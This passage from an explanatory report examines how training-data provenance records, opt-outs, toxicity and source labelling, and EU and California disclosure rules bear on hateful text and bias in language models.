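| Training corpus | The forum's address, if the developer kept it | Often everything except the text |

The record loses the original source at the screenshot, before any AI company is involved, so every later entry can be accurate and still give the wrong origin. A developer who tries to exclude the private group by its address will remove nothing, because no document in the corpus has that address. If the author deletes the original, the forum's copy stays up and nobody notifies the developer.

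Matching the content itself can find some copies of a deleted post. A platform could compute a digital fingerprint of the post, and developers could search their corpora for matches. Child-protection organisations already share fingerprints of abuse images this way. A paraphrase would not match, though, and no similar arrangement seems to exist for removing hateful posts from training data.

### Datasheets and audits

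In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document in which the dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. The questions include whether the data might be offensive or threatening if viewed directly, whether the people in it consented, and how they can withdraw consent.

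Because of datasheets, researchers now expect documentation, but they don't always provide it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent of a datasheet for a model. A datasheet also describes a dataset as a whole, so it can show that a corpus includes forum posts without helping anyone find a particular post.

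The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal researchers, reconstructs records that dataset builders left incomplete. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), traced the sources, licences and conditions of 1,858 datasets in 44 collections used for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and that more than half of the licences they listed were wrong. The group also released a tool that lets developers filter datasets by these properties and generates a provenance card for their selection.

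This was an improvement for anyone choosing fine-tuning data. It helps less with text from hateful communities, because most of that text probably enters models through pretraining crawls, and because a licence doesn't indicate what kind of community wrote it.

### Opt-outs

A second audit by the same group, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), covered 14,000 web domains that supply pretraining corpora. Within a year, new robots.txt restrictions had barred compliant crawlers from about 5% of all tokens in C4 and 28% of the tokens from its most actively maintained sources. The audit also found that a site's robots.txt file often conflicted with its terms of service, so a crawler that followed one could violate the other.

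Site administrators control both documents. A forum member who wants their posts kept out of training can't opt out if the administrator does nothing, and administrators who want a hateful forum's ideas to spread have no reason to block crawlers. If well-run sites opt out faster than neglected ones, hateful text could become a larger share of what crawlers collect. This is a guess, because the audit didn't measure it.

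Telegram restricts data collection for AI more than most platforms do. Duong (2026), in *Telegram prohibits collecting data for AI use*, reports that in February 2026 Telegram banned all users, businesses and outside services from collecting its data to train, fine-tune or test AI models. The ban gives Telegram grounds to act against scrapers, but there is no public evidence of its effect. Duong points out that Telegram's group chats are not end-to-end encrypted and that bots can read their history, so collection remains technically easy. The ban also doesn't remove copies that already exist, such as the TeraGram archive.

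Opt-outs therefore help publishers and platforms that want control over their material. Their effect on learned bias is unknown, and there is little reason to expect a large one.

### Withdrawn datasets

Withdrawing a dataset stops official downloads but doesn't delete existing copies. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built 80 Million Tiny Images in 2008 by running image searches for tens of thousands of English nouns and labelling each picture with its search term. The nouns came from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the dataset used racist and misogynistic slurs as labels for pictures of people. Its creators withdrew it that June and asked others to delete their copies. They didn't try to clean it, partly because 32-by-32-pixel pictures are hard for a person to check.

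The record of search terms made the problem easy to find, because a critic only had to read the list of labels. The slurs came from a dictionary, so hateful labels can enter a dataset without coming from a hateful community. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small datasets drawn from the collection, are still standard tests in image recognition. Their labels are ordinary words such as "cat" and "truck", so they don't pass on the slurs, but they show how parts of a dataset can stay in use after the whole is withdrawn.

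LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to captioned images, went offline in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material. Its builders reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. Because the dataset records the address of each image, anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the same entries.

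The reissue did not target hateful captions like those Birhane and colleagues found in LAION's English data, so it is not evidence about racial bias. It also did not change image generators already trained on the original, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people had downloaded. The builders of a public dataset cannot make every user delete their copy or retrain their models.

### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

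A developer can also keep the hateful text and mark it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), using a corpus that came mostly from Common Crawl. They divided it into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. About 4% of passages scored 0.5 or more. Novels in one book collection had the highest rate, at 18%.

They then added a label to the start of 90% of the toxic passages and many of the passages that scored below 0.1. The label was either a number, such as "toxicity: 0.5", or a sentence, such as "This is a toxic post.", depending on the version. They left the remaining passages unlabelled so that the models would also learn to work without labels. When using a model, they put the non-toxic label before each prompt. For comparison, they trained models on a filtered corpus in which harmless passages replaced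 the toxic ones.

The table gives average changes from an untreated model, across two model sizes and two amounts of training. Toxic output is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

| Method | Toxic output | Detection of offensive text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering with replacement | −17% | +2.5% |
| Number labels | −54% | +1.4% |
| Sentence labels | −61% | +1.3% |

Labelling reduced toxic output clearly more than filtering did, including in a larger model with 8.3 billion parameters, where labelling reduced it by 69.5% and filtering by 19.6%. The benefit depended almost entirely on requesting non-toxic text in the prompt. Without that request, sentence labels reduced toxic output by only about 7%, less than filtering did. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls the prompt can also use the toxic label to increase toxic output.

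Perspective assigned the labels and also graded the output, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. Perspective also treats dialects unevenly. Labelling keeps harmless posts in African American English in the training data, but a model could learn to associate the dialect with the toxic label and avoid it when asked to be polite. The researchers didn't test for this or for stereotypes.

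*Safety Pretraining* removes the need for a request. It inserts a warning token at random points in unsafe passages only. When the model writes, the software compares several possible continuations and avoids those that seem likely to lead to the token. This label also depends on a classifier's judgement of the text.

### Labels that name the source

Labelling by source needs no toxicity classifier, because most crawled pages come with their addresses. The idea dates back at least to CTRL, a 2019 language model trained with codes for the subreddit or web address of its texts. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) revived it on a larger scale, putting each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% used no labels, because a model trained only on labelled text did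 much worse without them. It scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained normally.

The labels were mainly meant to make training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with them matched the average test results of an ordinary model while using a third less data. The labels could also steer what the model wrote. The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. When the prompt started with Wikipedia's address, the texts were several times less toxic than those the ordinary model wrote without a label.

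The label also affected accuracy. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no label, 53.6% with 4chan's address in front of the question, and 60.9% with a trivia site's address. A model trained this way has evidently learned to associate different sites with different kinds of text, and it can avoid much of 4chan's style when given another address.

However, the ordinary model was also less toxic when prompted with Wikipedia's address, though the drop was smaller. Part of the effect may be that encyclopedia entries rarely contain insults. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't measure stereotypes. Lower toxicity may not mean less stereotyping. In Ali and colleagues' comparison with web pages, the Wikipedia models were less hostile but not clearly less stereotyped about gender.

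The labels worked even when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, which suggests that they work mainly by grouping pages from the same source. A developer could therefore train with source labels that don't name private communities.

At least one large open model has since been trained with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining text that begins with its content type, language, domain and source, again for efficiency. However, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites an experiment in which such labels helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was.

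Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why a label might help a model resist hostile text in its prompt. Without a label, the model has to infer the source *f* from the preceding words. Its prediction for the next word *x* after context *c* is then an average over the possible sources:

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_f p(x\mid c,f)\,p(f\mid c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an insult coming next is 0.1% in Wikipedia and 5% on a forum. If the text so far has a 10% chance of being from the forum, the chance of an insult is 0.59%. After a few rude sentences, the chance that the text is from the forum might rise to 60%, which raises the chance of an insult to 3.04%. A model that relies fully on a Wikipedia label stays at 0.1%, although in practice the rude sentences would still affect its prediction somewhat.

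An ordinary label is part of the same text as the prompt, so a user can contradict it. Castillo and colleagues therefore built models that receive labels through a separate channel, which the text can't alter. Their three-billion-parameter model resisted attempts to override its steering much better than comparable open models. Its labels are 844 features that describe the text's content instead of its source, partly because a developer who picks a few labels in advance must retrain the model to add another. Nobody seems to have used this channel for community names or tested whether it reduces stereotypes.

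### Would disclosure rules reveal a hateful forum?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain, and the required detail depends on how the developer got the data:

- For its own crawls, a developer lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
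- For public datasets, including Common Crawl, it names and links to the large ones, meaning those that make up over 3% of its public data of that type.
- For licensed data, it states only that licences exist and whether they cover text, images or something else.
- For private datasets from other third parties, it gives names only if they are already publicly known.
- For data from its own users, it describes in general terms which services the data came from.

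The Washington Post's ranking of the domains in C4 suggests what this would reveal. The corpus has 15.7 million domains, so the top 10% is about 1.57 million. If a large company had crawled the same pages itself, its list would include the forums Stormfront (27,505th) and Kiwi Farms (378,986th). A small company would list only 1,000 domains, which would include the anti-immigration site VDARE (993rd) but neither forum. If either company had downloaded C4 instead, its summary could just name C4. Researchers could then examine the public corpus, but they wouldn't know exactly which pages the company had filtered out.

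The list also names only domains, so a racist subreddit would appear as reddit.com, along with everything else on the site. Posts from a private group on the developer's own platform would be covered by a phrase such as "social media posts". The template has a section on removing illegal content, but it calls for a general description of the measures, and much hateful speech is legal.

Large companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, all from smaller developers, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, in which Microsoft answered a question about public training data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

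That search took place before enforcement began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

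California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must disclose information on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the datasets contain personal information, and whether the developer cleaned them. But the law requires only a "high-level summary". This wording replaced a stricter draft that called for a description of each dataset, according to an article from the law firm ECJ Law.

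In practice, the summaries are vague. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. A summary that broad wouldn't reveal whether the data included a hateful forum, let alone a private group.

xAI is challenging even this limited disclosure in court, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. California argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law during the case because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

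### Do records reduce bias by themselves?

A record of data origin changes a model only if someone uses it to select, label or remove data. No study seems to have compared the bias of models trained on well-documented and poorly documented versions of the same corpus. If the text were identical, there would be no reason to expect a difference.

The evidence that records make other work possible is much stronger. Gehman and colleagues needed Reddit's link records to find pages that banned communities had shared. Yoder and colleagues needed the source of each post to label their training data. Yahia and colleagues could compare models trained with and without Reddit because Dolma's builders had kept its sources separate. The record helped to rule out Reddit, an obvious candidate, as the main cause of the stereotypes.

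Source labels are the most promising direct use of provenance records, and Li and colleagues' mixture of C4 and 4chan posts would be a good way to test them. Researchers could train one model with every 4chan post labelled and another on the same posts without labels, then prompt the labelled model with an ordinary site's label and compare the toxicity and stereotypes in both models' output. If the labelled model could still recognise hatred but was less likely to express it, developers, many of whom now discard provenance records after cleaning the text, would have a reason to keep them throughout training.
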